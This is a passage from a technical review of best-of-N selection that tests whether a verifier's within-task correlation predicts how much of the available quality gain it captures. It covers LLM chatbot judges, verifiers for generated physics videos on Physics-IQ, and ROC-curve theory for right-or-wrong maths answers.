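| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% | −4.4 | 60.7% |

The mean absolute difference is about 3.5 points. If we use the pooled correlations instead, which range from 0.31 to 0.87, the predictions are too high for all five judges and the mean error is about 15 points. The within-task correlation predicts far better here, although it puts Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini in the wrong order.

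Sampling error could account for most of the remaining differences. When Landesberg estimated the main judge's capture from labels on a tenth of the prompts, about 500, the 95% interval widened to roughly ±6 points. All five judges are within that distance of the prediction. The six-point shortfall in the main test is harder to attribute to sampling error because that test used ten times as many prompts.

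Five points are too few to show that the relationship is linear, and GPT-5.2 is the only judge with a correlation above 0.5. Its lead may come partly from its similarity to GPT-5, which made the labels. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

The preprint also includes a table of predictions for best-of-four selection, which disagrees with the Gaussian formula. It lists the within-task correlation required as 0.17 for 25% capture, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. The main judge had a correlation of 0.27 but captured only 21%, less than the 25% the table gives for 0.17. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a mean error of about 7 points for the five judges, twice that of the Gaussian formula. The interpolated predictions are reasonably accurate for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 but too high by 10 points or more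 for the other three. Landesberg's rule of thumb that selection becomes worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.4 comes from this table, but the threshold depends on the headroom and the cost of the extra replies.

### Results on other data

The agreement with the formula is much less consistent outside this sample.

| Test | Within-task correlation | Capture | Difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
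| PPE-MATH, best of four | 0.30 | 31.8% | +1.5 |
| RewardBench 2, best of four | 0.63 | 86.7% | +23.7 |
| HelpSteer2, best of two | 0.62 | 49.5% | −12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5.2 as reference | 0.54 | 52% | −2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with GPT-5.2 as reference | 0.29 | 2% | −27 |
| Pilot with repeated samples from one model | 0.29 | 2.2% | −27 |

PPE-MATH has 512 problems with 32 answers each, and each answer is labeled right or wrong. RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models, and Landesberg used 300 of its prompts. Its labels also have only two values, which can make capture higher than the correlation, as in the earlier example where the correlation was 0.80 and capture was 1. But PPE-MATH is almost exactly on the line, so two-valued labels don't always cause a large departure from it.

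HelpSteer2 consists of pairs of replies with human ratings, and Landesberg again used 300 prompts. Capture was 12 points below the prediction. A judge that is very good at spotting lopsided pairs but poor at close ones can have a Pearson correlation well above its capture, because large score gaps on the lopsided pairs also raise the correlation. Ties, which made up 31.7% of the pairs, would also lower capture. With so few prompts, chance could explain some of the gap too.

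The pilot has the most realistic design for best-of-N sampling. Landesberg drew four replies to each prompt from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but capture was only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so this estimate is too unreliable to show a serious failure of the formula. Scaling up the uncertainty from the main test gives a margin of very roughly ±30 points, so a true capture of 29% is still plausible. Landesberg also treats the numbers as preliminary.

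The 2% for GPT-4.1-nano is harder to interpret. If that model was also the judge in the main test, as seems likely, its capture fell from 21% to 2% while its correlation barely changed. Switching the reference from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 doesn't obviously explain the drop, because a worse match with the reference should have lowered the correlation too.

### Do ties explain the shortfall?

Landesberg attributes most of the six-point shortfall in the main test to ties. The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both replies the same score in 67% of the pairs. In a 500-prompt subsample, at least two replies shared the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice was almost always partly random.

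Ties for the top score limit how much of the headroom a judge can capture. In the Gaussian model, a judge that correctly identifies the best two of four replies but can't separate them captures 64% of the headroom on average. A judge that identifies only the worst reply and ties the other three captures 33%.

But the preprint's own simulation gives little support to the idea that 20 score levels are too few. Landesberg held the underlying noise fixed and rounded simulated scores to fewer and fewer levels. Capture was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels lowered capture by 2.7 points, or about a twentieth, whereas the main judge fell short of its predicted capture by more than a fifth. Landesberg nevertheless calls the 20 levels a meaningful bottleneck.

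How unevenly the scores are spread may matter more than the number of levels. In the public sample, Sood found that 61% of the judge's 480 scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 86% were 0.85 or higher. A judge that gives most replies the same high score effectively has far fewer than 20 levels.

A simplified judge with only two scores shows how much this can matter. If 79% of replies get the higher score, two replies tie 67% of the time. For normally distributed quality and four candidates, the extended formula from the last section gives a capture of 0.50ρ. If only 21% of replies get the higher score, the tie rate is the same, but capture is 0.96ρ. With ρ = 0.27, the two captures are 13% and 26%.

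The judge can reject the occasional bad reply in the first case but chooses at random among the rest, while in the second it can pick out an unusually good one. Real scores have more than two values, but Sood's sample looks more like the first case. Ties near the top could therefore explain the whole shortfall, although the simulation with 20 levels doesn't show such an effect.

Ties don't explain the differences among the five judges, however. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in about 60% of pairs and still captured more of the gain than the formula predicts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had slightly fewer ties and captured less. A high tie rate also tends to lower the correlation, so the prediction already includes part of its effect.

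### Breaking the ties

Showing the judge two replies together and asking which is better can reduce ties. In an audit with two candidates per prompt, this raised capture from 21.1% to 61.2%. The separate scores evidently didn't reflect all the differences the judge could detect between replies.

With four candidates the evidence is mixed. Landesberg first ranked replies by how many comparisons they had won in his existing records. The within-task correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.36 and capture from 20.7% to 51.3%. That capture is 15 percentage points above the Gaussian prediction, but the records contained all six possible comparisons for only one prompt in 5,000, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

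He then ran a stricter audit in which the judge compared every pair. This time, comparing replies did worse than scoring each one separately, for both judges he tried.

| Judge | Prompts | Capture with separate scores | Capture with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). These audits are small, and GPT-4.1-mini's 26.2% is far below the 43.6% it captured on the 500-prompt sample. They don't prove that comparisons are worse in general, but we can't assume the big gain with two candidates will hold with four.

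Another way to break ties is to score each reply several times and average the results. Averaging five scores per reply reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Perhaps the judge could not distinguish most of the tied replies, so averaging mostly replaced random choices with choices based on noise. Rescoring only the top two replies, and only when their scores were close, gave an accuracy of 51.0% with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

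Landesberg also added reply length to the calibration curve. Capture rose by an average of 2.6 points, but the calibrated scores put fewer pairs in the right order. He says that length improves capture by breaking ties, even though neither longer nor shorter replies are reliably better. This explanation is incomplete, because an uninformative tie-breaking rule would give the same expected capture as choosing randomly among the tied replies. Either length carries some information about the labels, at least when the differences are large, or the original tie-breaking rule was worse than random.

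A developer could send only the doubtful prompts to a better and more expensive verifier. The gap between the top two scores did not help find those prompts because it was nearly always zero. Asking the judge for a confidence interval with each score worked better. When the reference label made the choice for a quarter of the prompts, average quality was 79.8 points if those prompts were picked at random and 80.8 if they were the ones with the widest intervals. A perfect choice of prompts would have given 83.6. The intervals' relative width helped even though they were too narrow, containing the reference value 74% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

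### Adding a bad candidate

The same judge can look much better if the candidates are easier to tell apart. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful replies to the main test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and capture rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs containing an unhelpful reply, but it was no better at choosing among the other four.

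We can roughly reproduce this increase from the headroom of 8.5 points and gain of 1.8 points estimated above. In 20 comparisons from the public sample, Sood found that the unhelpful reply scored 64.5 points lower than the standard one on average. Adding a fifth candidate that much worse than the others lowers the pool's average by 12.9 points. If the judge never picks it, the gain over a random pick increases to 14.7 points and the headroom to 21.4, so capture is 0.69. The user would receive the same replies as before, since only the random-pick baseline has changed.

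A test that includes terrible answers can still measure a verifier's value correctly. If a generator produces a terrible answer one time in five, a verifier that filters out those answers is useful, and a random pick is the right baseline. But if the candidates in practice are all competent, the same test will greatly overstate the verifier's benefit. Landesberg recommends testing judges on candidates as similar to one another as those the judges will face in use.

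Tie rates also depend on the candidates. Sood compared the standard reply with another reply to the same prompt in 49 cases. The judge declared ties in 12 of 14 pairs from the same model and prompt, 9 of 15 pairs in which the system prompt differed, and 2 of 20 pairs with an unhelpful reply.

Sood reports that the judge was right in 84.6% of the pairs where it gave the two replies different scores, and concludes that such judges are better at comparing replies than at measuring their quality. But in 18 of its 22 correct choices, the rejected reply was unhelpful. In the 29 pairs without an unhelpful reply, the judge gave different scores only eight times and was right in four of them. Eight pairs are too few to estimate its accuracy, but they provide no evidence that it can choose the better of two competent replies.

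## Generated videos of physical events: the relation tested across scene families

Jiang and colleagues tested the formula on generated videos, judging quality against recordings of the real events instead of another model's ratings. The scenes come from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced to check whether video generators have learned principles such as fluid dynamics, optics and magnetism. Each scene shows the start of a real experiment, such as a ball rolling towards a rubber duck, and the generator must produce the next five seconds.

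The benchmark has 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles, for 198 scenes in total. Jiang and colleagues call the three views of one experiment an event family. They used three generators, Wan2.2-5B, ABot-14B and Cosmos3-Nano. They compared pool sizes on the 192 scenes, from 64 families, that had all 16 candidates.

Physics-IQ compares the generated video with the recording on where, when and how much movement occurs, and also compares them pixel by pixel. On its scale of 0 to 100, 100 means roughly that the video matches the recording as well as a second recording of the same experiment would. Quality here therefore means resemblance to one real outcome. The score also includes some irrelevant movement. *Physics-IQ Verified* found artifacts in 59 of the 198 recordings, such as the motion of the tool that releases a falling object. The original benchmark defines its score only for a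 whole set of videos, so picking the best candidate for a scene requires a per-video version. The headroom depends partly on how that version weights the four measurements.

### What the verifiers measure

The most elaborate of the verifiers is the flow residual, which Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, compute with the video generator itself. Such generators learn by mixing real videos with random noise and predicting the direction from the video to the noise. To score a finished video, one adds noise to its compressed representation and checks how well the generator predicts that direction:

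$$\text{flow residual} = \left\lVert \hat v(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0) \right\rVert^2$$

Here z₀ is the compressed video, ε is the noise, z_t is their mixture at noise level t, c is the input image and text, and v̂ is the generator's prediction. The verifier averages this error over several noise levels and picks the video with the lowest average. A generator trained on real footage should predict realistic motion more accurately. Hassan and colleagues paired 45 real videos with generated ones that broke a physical law, and the real video had the lower error in 37 pairs. They picked those failures by hand, so this test was easier than ranking several ordinary generated videos of the same scene.

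Cycle consistency also uses the generator, measuring how well a round trip through the model preserves a video. VideoReward is a reward model trained on human preferences between videos. The low-motion rule picks the candidate with the smallest differences between successive frames.

In this experiment, generating one video takes 20 evaluations of the generator. The flow residual adds four evaluations per candidate, cycle consistency adds ten, and low motion adds none. Scoring four candidates for cycle consistency therefore takes as many evaluations as generating two more videos.

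### Does correlation predict capture?

To test the relation directly, Jiang and colleagues divided the 66 families into five groups and compared capture with the mean within-pool Pearson correlation in each group. They set the passing thresholds for slope, intercept, R² and average error before computing the result. On the held-out points, the correlations accounted for about 63% of the variance in capture (R² = 0.629).

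Much of this apparently strong support could arise automatically. The formula has no parameters to fit, so holding out a group of families does not change its predictions. The correlation and the capture are also computed from the same videos and quality scores. Even a verifier that assigns random scores will happen to give the best video the top score in some pools, which raises both the correlation and the capture in those pools.

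In the Gaussian model with random scores, the Pearson correlation between score and quality in a pool of four has a correlation of about 0.75 with the quality of the pick, measured in that pool's standard deviations from its mean. That is an R² of 0.56, even though the verifier is useless. Averaging both numbers over several pools doesn't weaken the link. In pools of 16, the R² is only 0.23. Real differences among verifiers probably contributed to the 0.629 as well, but we can't tell how much from that figure.

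In a second check, Jiang and colleagues estimated the correlation from 27 scene families and used it to predict capture in the other 39, so the two quantities came from separate data. The predictions had a mean absolute error of 0.070, or seven percentage points of capture, and a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with actual capture. The formula's average error was smaller for Landesberg's five chatbot judges, at about 3.5 points, but there the correlation and capture came from the same prompts.

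An error of seven points is about as small as one could expect with this much data. Correlations in pools of four are mostly noise, and 27 families provide only 81 pools. Even if the formula were exactly right, sampling error alone would produce a mean error of roughly 0.08 for pools of four and 0.05 for pools of 16, assuming each comparison uses every scene in its group and the three views of an experiment are independent. The check is therefore consistent with the formula but too coarse to rule out departures of several points.

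Jiang and colleagues also designed this test after the main analysis, which had already included all 66 families, so it was not a test on new data. They withdraw an earlier reading of their results as a universal law and limit the claim to the video settings they studied.

Predicting capture from the correlation and measuring it directly both require quality scores for every candidate in the calibration pools, but the correlation can be estimated more precisely. Measured capture depends on which single candidate the verifier picked in each pool, while the correlation uses all of them. For a weak verifier in the Gaussian model, the correlation needs about half as many pools of four as direct measurement to reach the same precision, or less than a quarter as many pools of 16. This extra precision is useful only if the formula for predicting capture is close to correct.

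Predictions were considerably worse for a generator left out of the calibration. The mean error was 0.146, which is large when most of the verifiers capture less than 30% of the headroom. This fits the earlier point that ρ depends on the candidates as well as the verifier, so I would remeasure the correlation for each new generator. With four candidates, picking by cycle consistency raised average quality by 2.5 points for Wan2.2-5B, 1.1 for ABot-14B and 6.0 for Cosmos3-Nano. The headroom may differ among the three, so these gains can't be compared directly as shares of headroom captured.

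### From four candidates to 16

In the Gaussian model, capture stays the same as the pool grows. Jiang and colleagues scored pools of 4 and 16 candidates from Wan2.2-5B, so this prediction can be tested. The first candidate for each scene serves as the random pick, and these picks score 25.07 on average. The captures below are calculated from the published averages.

| Selector | Quality with 4 | Quality with 16 | Capture with 4 | Capture with 16 |
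|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow residual | 25.30 | 24.55 | 2% | −3% |
| VideoReward | 25.76 | 25.16 | 7% | 0.5% |
| ABot-14B as verifier | 26.59 | 28.23 | 15% | 16% |
| Cycle consistency | 27.53 | 27.79 | 25% | 14% |
| Low motion | 30.33 | 31.90 | 52% | 35% |
| Oracle | 35.09 | 44.32 | 100% | 100% |

Quadrupling the number of videos in the pool raises the oracle's score by 9.2 points (95% interval 7.4 to 11.1), but low motion improves by only 1.6 points and cycle consistency by only 0.3. If low motion had kept its capture of 52%, the videos it selected would have averaged about 35.2 instead of 31.9.

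The baseline is somewhat uncertain because it rests on one video per scene instead of the average of the pool. When Physics-IQ Verified ran six generators four times each, the average over a full set of 198 videos typically varied by one or two points between runs. VideoReward's gain of 0.7 points is smaller than that variation, so its drop from 7% to 0.5% is probably noise around zero. The declines for the two better selectors are more reliable. If the true average of a random pick were one point higher, low motion would still fall from 47% to 32% and cycle consistency from 16% to 9%. If it were one point lower, they would fall from 57% to 39% and from 31% to 18%.

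Part of the decline comes from the shape of the quality distribution. If quality were normally distributed, headroom should grow by a factor of 1.72 between four and 16 candidates, from 10.0 to 17.2 points. It grew to 19.3, which suggests that some scenes have a few unusually good candidates. Under the extended formula, with normally distributed scores, this would lower every capture by about a tenth, taking low motion from 52% to 47%. Low motion fell to 35%, and the rest of its decline presumably comes from the scores. A plausible explanation is that the stillest of four videos is often one with a steady camera, while the stillest of 16 is more likely to be one in which the ball never moves.

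The decline is consistent with the average error of seven points in the calibration check. A single prediction of 44% for low motion would be about eight points too low with four candidates and about nine points too high with 16. Errors of that size can look like random scatter even when they follow a clear pattern.

### Opportunity and alignment

Jiang and colleagues split each change in quality into two parts. Opportunity is what the verifier gains because the larger pool has more headroom. Alignment is what it gains or loses because its capture changes. Writing H for headroom and C for capture, their figures match

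$$\text{opportunity} = \frac{C_4 + C_{16}}{2}\,(H_{16} - H_4), \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{H_4 + H_{16}}{2}\,(C_{16} - C_4)$$

The opportunity and alignment terms always add up to the total change. For cycle consistency, the average capture is 0.193 and the headroom grows by 9.23, so the opportunity term is 1.78 points. The average headroom is 14.6 and capture falls by 0.104, so the alignment term is −1.52 points. The total change is therefore an increase of 0.26 points.

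They report this split for cycle consistency and for two selectors that use real recordings. Physics-IQ includes a second take of each experiment. The held-out retrieval selector compares candidates with second takes from other families, while the paired-future selector uses the second take of the same experiment. We calculated the low-motion row in the table from the averages above.

| Selector | Change from 4 to 16 | Opportunity | Alignment | 95% interval for alignment |
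|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle consistency | +0.26 | +1.78 | −1.52 | −3.36 to +0.51 |
| Held-out retrieval | −0.61 | +2.75 | −3.36 | −5.43 to −1.24 |
| Low motion | +1.57 | +4.06 | −2.49 | not reported |
| Paired future | +4.80 | +6.13 | −1.33 | −3.01 to +0.47 |

If capture were independent of N, alignment would be zero. It is negative in all four rows, but only the interval for held-out retrieval excludes zero. The four results also aren't independent, because all the selectors choose from the same videos, and an unusual run of excellent candidates would lower every capture at once. The ABot-14B verifier is an exception, with an alignment of about +0.2. So capture can fall substantially between four and 16 candidates, and fairly clearly did for one selector, but the data don't show that it always does.

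Held-out retrieval is the most discouraging case. Its capture fell from 41% to 18%, and its picks from the pool of 16 were slightly worse on average than those from the pool of four. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as overoptimization of the score.

They also tried to save computing power by using the scores to decide how many candidates to generate for each scene. On 198 scenes, the best of 12 stopping rules did worse than giving every scene the same number of candidates, by 0.9 points for one generator and 1.0 for another. An allocation based on the true quality scores would have gained 2.6 and 3.3 points. The scores evidently don't predict well enough which scenes would benefit from more attempts.

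### Why the stillest video scores well

The scoring method explains much of why a rule that ignores physics beats three trained models. Most of the Physics-IQ measurements compare regions of movement, and the real recordings come from a fixed camera. If the camera in a generated video drifts, the whole picture counts as moving and matches the recording poorly. In Physics-IQ Verified, more explicit prompts raised the original score of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, from 12.7 to 25.3, and the researchers attribute much of this gain to less unwanted camera motion.

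Low motion therefore partly detects camera drift, which is a real defect in this benchmark but has little to do with whether a ball bounces correctly. Its success also depends on how much movement the real recording contains, which Jiang and colleagues used to divide the experiments in half. In the half with more movement, choosing the stillest of four candidates gained 3.0 points for Wan2.2-5B and 4.4 for Cosmos3-Nano, but lost 0.9 for ABot-14B. In the calmer half, the gains work out at roughly 7 to 10 points for all three. A within-task correlation averaged over all scenes hides this difference and would mislead anyone who applied the rule mainly to scenes with a lot of movement.

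### Conflicting results for the same verifiers

The near-zero capture of the flow residual is surprising, because Hassan and colleagues found a clear benefit on the same benchmark with what appears to be the same generator. With 16 candidates from Wan2.2-5B, a random pick scored 29.45 and the pick made by their best version of the flow residual scored 32.46. They didn't report an oracle score, but if the headroom was about 19 points, as in the later experiment, the gain of 3.0 points captured about 16% of it.

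Hassan and colleagues implemented the verifier differently from Jiang and colleagues, giving more weight to moving parts of the picture and to the noise levels with the most stable errors. They also used four random draws at each of four noise levels, for 16 evaluations per video, while Jiang and colleagues used four evaluations. Hassan and colleagues' plainer version, without the extra weight on moving parts, scored 31.47. The random baselines are also more than four points apart, so the candidates can't have been equivalent. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, but verifiers with the same name can clearly differ in capture.

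Selecting by flow residual also helped among high-motion videos, so the benefit doesn't come only from choosing still ones. In a separate comparison with a faster generator, Hassan and colleagues sorted videos into three groups by amount of motion. Videos picked by the flow residual scored 7.2 points higher than random ones in the low-motion group and 7.4 points higher in the high-motion group, but no higher in the middle group. People also judged the lower-residual video more physically plausible in 67.3% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a low-residual video with a high-residual one, which is an easier test than picking the best of a pool.

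Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, give similarly mixed results. In the tests by Hassan and colleagues, videos picked by Qwen 7B scored 28.51, about a point below random selection. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) asked three such models whether each video was physically plausible, yes or no, and found no consistent improvement in Physics-IQ Verified scores as the pool grew from two to eight candidates. But in *GEOPHYS* (2026), videos that Qwen3-VL picked from 16 candidates generated by MAGI-1 4.5B scored 30.1, compared with 18.8 with no verifier and 34.0 with GEOPHYS's own verifier.

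The way the videos were scored may explain some of this. Yes-or-no answers leave many candidates tied, and ties do more harm as the pool grows. GEOPHYS instead used the model's internal score for the positive answer, which can separate two videos that would both get a "yes". The generators also differ. MAGI-1's low starting score suggests that many of its candidates had obvious faults, which even a mediocre verifier can avoid.

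### A selector chosen after the results

CVA-Select, the best practical selector in the experiment, adds a standardized score for low motion to a standardized general score based on the outcomes of other event families. With four candidates, it averages 36.60 over the three generators, compared with 31.10 for a single video. Its capture for Wan2.2-5B is about 57%.

Jiang and colleagues chose this combination after comparing all seven possible combinations of three signals on the same scenes, and they present the result as descriptive. The highest of seven noisy averages tends to be too high, just as the highest-scoring candidate in a pool tends to have a score that overstates its quality. The margin is also tiny, since the general score alone averages 36.55 and low motion alone 36.38. Jiang and colleagues report no confidence interval for CVA-Select and no result for 16 candidates.

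Adding cycle consistency as a third signal lowered the average to 36.01. The Gaussian model shows how an informative signal can do this. If two standardized scores have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with quality and a correlation r with each other, their sum has a correlation of

$$\rho_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\rho_1 + \rho_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r}}$$

with quality. Even when the two scores are unrelated (r = 0), adding the second helps only if ρ₂ is more than 41% of ρ₁. With r = 0.5, it must be more than 73%. A weak signal that overlaps with a strong one mostly adds noise, unless it gets a smaller weight.

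The combination had mixed results elsewhere. On 174 robot scenes from PAI-Bench, with eight candidates each, it raised the average score for all three generators by 0.003 to 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. The motion signal favored more motion there instead of less, because that benchmark rewards adequate movement. On 180 tasks from OpenS2V, which tests whether a video preserves a given subject, each pool contained one candidate from each of four sources. CVA-Select averaged 0.399, lower than the 0.413 that a developer who knew the best single source could get without a verifier by always taking its candidate.

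### Using a recording of the real outcome

The paired-future selector captures 71% of the headroom with four candidates and 62% with 16, far more than any practical verifier. It compares each candidate with a second recording of the same experiment, while the benchmark scores the candidates against the first. Such a recording would not be available when predicting an event, so Jiang and colleagues treat this selector as an upper bound and exclude it from their main comparisons.

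Only the oracle is strictly an upper bound. The paired-future selector uses a formula that combines the overlap in movement with differences in appearance, timing and amount of motion, and a better formula might capture more. With the right information, going from four to 16 candidates added 4.8 points, which shows that the excellent candidates in the larger pools are identifiable in principle. But when Jiang and colleagues blended the flow residual into a selector based on the same recordings, average quality fell by 1.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the generator.

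## Maths answers that are right or wrong: pass rate and the ROC curve

Physics-IQ grades videos on a continuous scale, but an answer to a maths problem is usually either right or wrong, so its quality is 1 or 0. This simplifies the theory, because each task's pass rate p determines both the average quality of the candidates and the headroom. But the data are then far from the Gaussian model, and the correlation between score and quality is a much less reliable guide to capture.

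### Headroom depends on the pass rate

A random pick is right with probability p. The oracle fails only if all N answers are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N when the answers are independent. The difference is

$$\text{headroom} = 1 - (1-p)^N - p$$

| Pass rate (p) | Headroom at N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
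| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Headroom can't exceed 1 − p, so a very easy task has almost none however many answers the model generates. A very hard task has almost none in a small pool, because the pool rarely contains a right answer, but its headroom keeps growing as the pool does. Headroom is largest at a pass rate of 0.5 for two candidates, 0.37 for four and 0.17 for 16.

The Gaussian formula does not capture this asymmetry. The standard deviation of quality is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it is 0.3 at pass rates of both 0.1 and 0.9. With 16 candidates, the formula gives a headroom of 0.53 in both cases, but the true values are 0.71 at the lower pass rate and 0.10 at the higher one.

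Putting a benchmark's average pass rate into the headroom formula also overstates the headroom when problems vary in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzed public samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The model's average pass rate was 27%. If every problem had that pass rate, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. The headroom at N = 10 was therefore 34 points instead of 69.

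With many more samples, the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%, but the share solved by majority vote stayed near 43%. Majority voting therefore achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain over the 27% baseline.

### Two candidates

With two candidates there is an exact formula for capture. Both answers are right with probability p², and then any choice is right. One is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and only then does the verifier matter. The chance that it scores the right answer higher is the AUC, counting a tie as half. The selected answer is therefore right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)·AUC, and subtracting p gives

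$$\text{gain} = p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1), \qquad \text{headroom} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{capture} = 2\,\text{AUC}-1$$

The pass rate cancels. A verifier with an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and captures nothing, one with 0.75 captures half of the headroom, and one with 0.9 captures 80%. (This is the Gini correlation from the earlier section, applied to right-or-wrong answers.)

The AUC here compares answers to the same task. The average across tasks weights each task's AUC by p(1 − p), so tasks the model solves about half the time count most. A pooled AUC, which also compares answers to different tasks, has the same problem as a pooled correlation. Iyengar measured both kinds of AUC for a language-model verifier of software fixes on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs. The pooled AUC was 0.79 and the within-task AUC was 0.75. For a choice between two answers, these would predict captures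 of 0.58 and 0.50.

### How the pass rate distorts the correlation

Suppose wrong answers get scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and right answers get scores from the same distribution shifted up by 1. The difference between a right answer's score and a wrong answer's score has a standard deviation of √2, so the right answer scores higher with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Capture at N = 2 is 0.52 for every pass rate.

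The correlation is different. The covariance of score and quality is p(1 − p), the variance of quality is also p(1 − p), and the variance of the scores is 1 + p(1 − p), so

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p(1-p)}}$$

The correlation is 0.45 when half of the answers are right but only 0.29 when a tenth of them are, even though the verifier separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases. It falls because the variance of quality shrinks when nearly all the answers are wrong or nearly all are right.

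The next table adds our own calculations for larger pools.

| Pass rate (p) | Correlation | Capture at N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The correlation underestimates capture in every cell. It is the same at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but with 16 candidates the capture is 0.33 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.86 at 0.9. At 0.1, there are typically only one or two right answers, and one of them has to outscore 14 or 15 wrong ones to be picked. At 0.9, the verifier picks a wrong answer only if one of the few wrong ones outscores all the right ones, which seldom happens.

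Correlations measured on different sets of problems can therefore rank two verifiers in the wrong order. In this model, a verifier with a correlation of 0.35 on problems with a pass rate of 0.5 has an AUC of 0.70 and captures 40% of the headroom in pools of two. One with a correlation of only 0.29 on problems with a pass rate of 0.1 captures 52%. This may partly explain why capture was far above the correlation on RewardBench 2 in Landesberg's tests, though the two were nearly equal on PPE-MATH.

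*UniScale* (2026) reports that one real verifier's scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions had a correlation of 0.51 with correctness and an AUC of 0.81. For pools of two, the correlation would predict a capture of 0.51 and the AUC would predict 0.61, so the choice of statistic changes the prediction by 0.10. Both statistics are pooled over questions, so neither is safe to use for selection within a question.

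The AUC also depends on what kinds of wrong answers the generator produces. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers a verifier that detects one kind of error perfectly but can't tell any other wrong answer from a right one. If a share q of the wrong answers contain only errors it can't detect, its AUC is 1 − q/2. On stored pools of GSM8K answers, changing the mix of errors lowered this AUC from 0.922 to 0.519. In pools of two, capture would fall from 0.84 to 0.04 with the same verifier. An AUC measured on one generator may therefore be useless for a better generator that no longer makes the errors the verifier can catch.

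### Accuracy from the whole ROC curve

With more than two candidates, the AUC is no longer enough to determine the accuracy of best-of-N. Dorner, Chen and colleagues proved in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that, for a single task, the pass rate and the verifier's ROC curve together determine this accuracy for every N.

To draw the ROC curve for a task, choose a threshold and accept every answer that scores at least that high. Let t be the share of right answers accepted and f the share of wrong answers accepted. A very high threshold accepts nothing, which puts the verifier at the bottom left of the plot, where f = t = 0. Lowering the threshold moves it up and to the right until it accepts everything, at f = t = 1. The curve t(f) gives the best true acceptance rate available at each false acceptance rate, and the AUC is the area under it. The theorem is

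$$\text{accuracy}_N = 1 - (1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(f)^{N-1}\,df, \qquad \psi(f) = (1-p)(1-f) + p\,(1-t(f))$$

The formula works by calculating the chance that a wrong answer wins. If a share f of wrong answers score higher than a given wrong answer, a random rival scores lower than it with probability ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f)), where the first term covers wrong rivals and the second covers right ones. All N − 1 rivals score lower with probability ψ(f)^(N−1). Among wrong answers, f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the integral averages over them. The result is multiplied by N because any of the N candidates could be this winner, and by 1 − p because that is the probability that each candidate is wrong.

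The theorem is closely related to the covariance formula from the earlier section, because ψ(f) is the percentile of the score among all answers. For a perfect verifier, t is always 1, and the theorem's formula reduces to the oracle's 1 − (1 − p)^N.

As the pool grows, accuracy depends more on the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve, which represents the highest scores. For example, suppose two verifiers give only pass or fail scores. A strict one passes half of the right answers and no wrong ones, while a lenient one passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75, and if p = 0.5, both select a right answer 62.5% of the time from pools of two. With 16 candidates, the strict verifier selects a right answer 99% of the time and the lenient one 67%.

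Dorner and colleagues also found the limit for very large N. If some right answers outscore every wrong answer, accuracy tends to 1. Otherwise it tends to

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-p)}$$

where r is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, or how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. For the lenient verifier r is 2, which gives the limit of 67%.

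If a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right). Dorner and colleagues showed that when the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as N increases.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theorem with small and mid-sized open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Each verifier reasoned about an answer step by step and then gave it a score from 0 to 10. Most tests used the average of five such scores.

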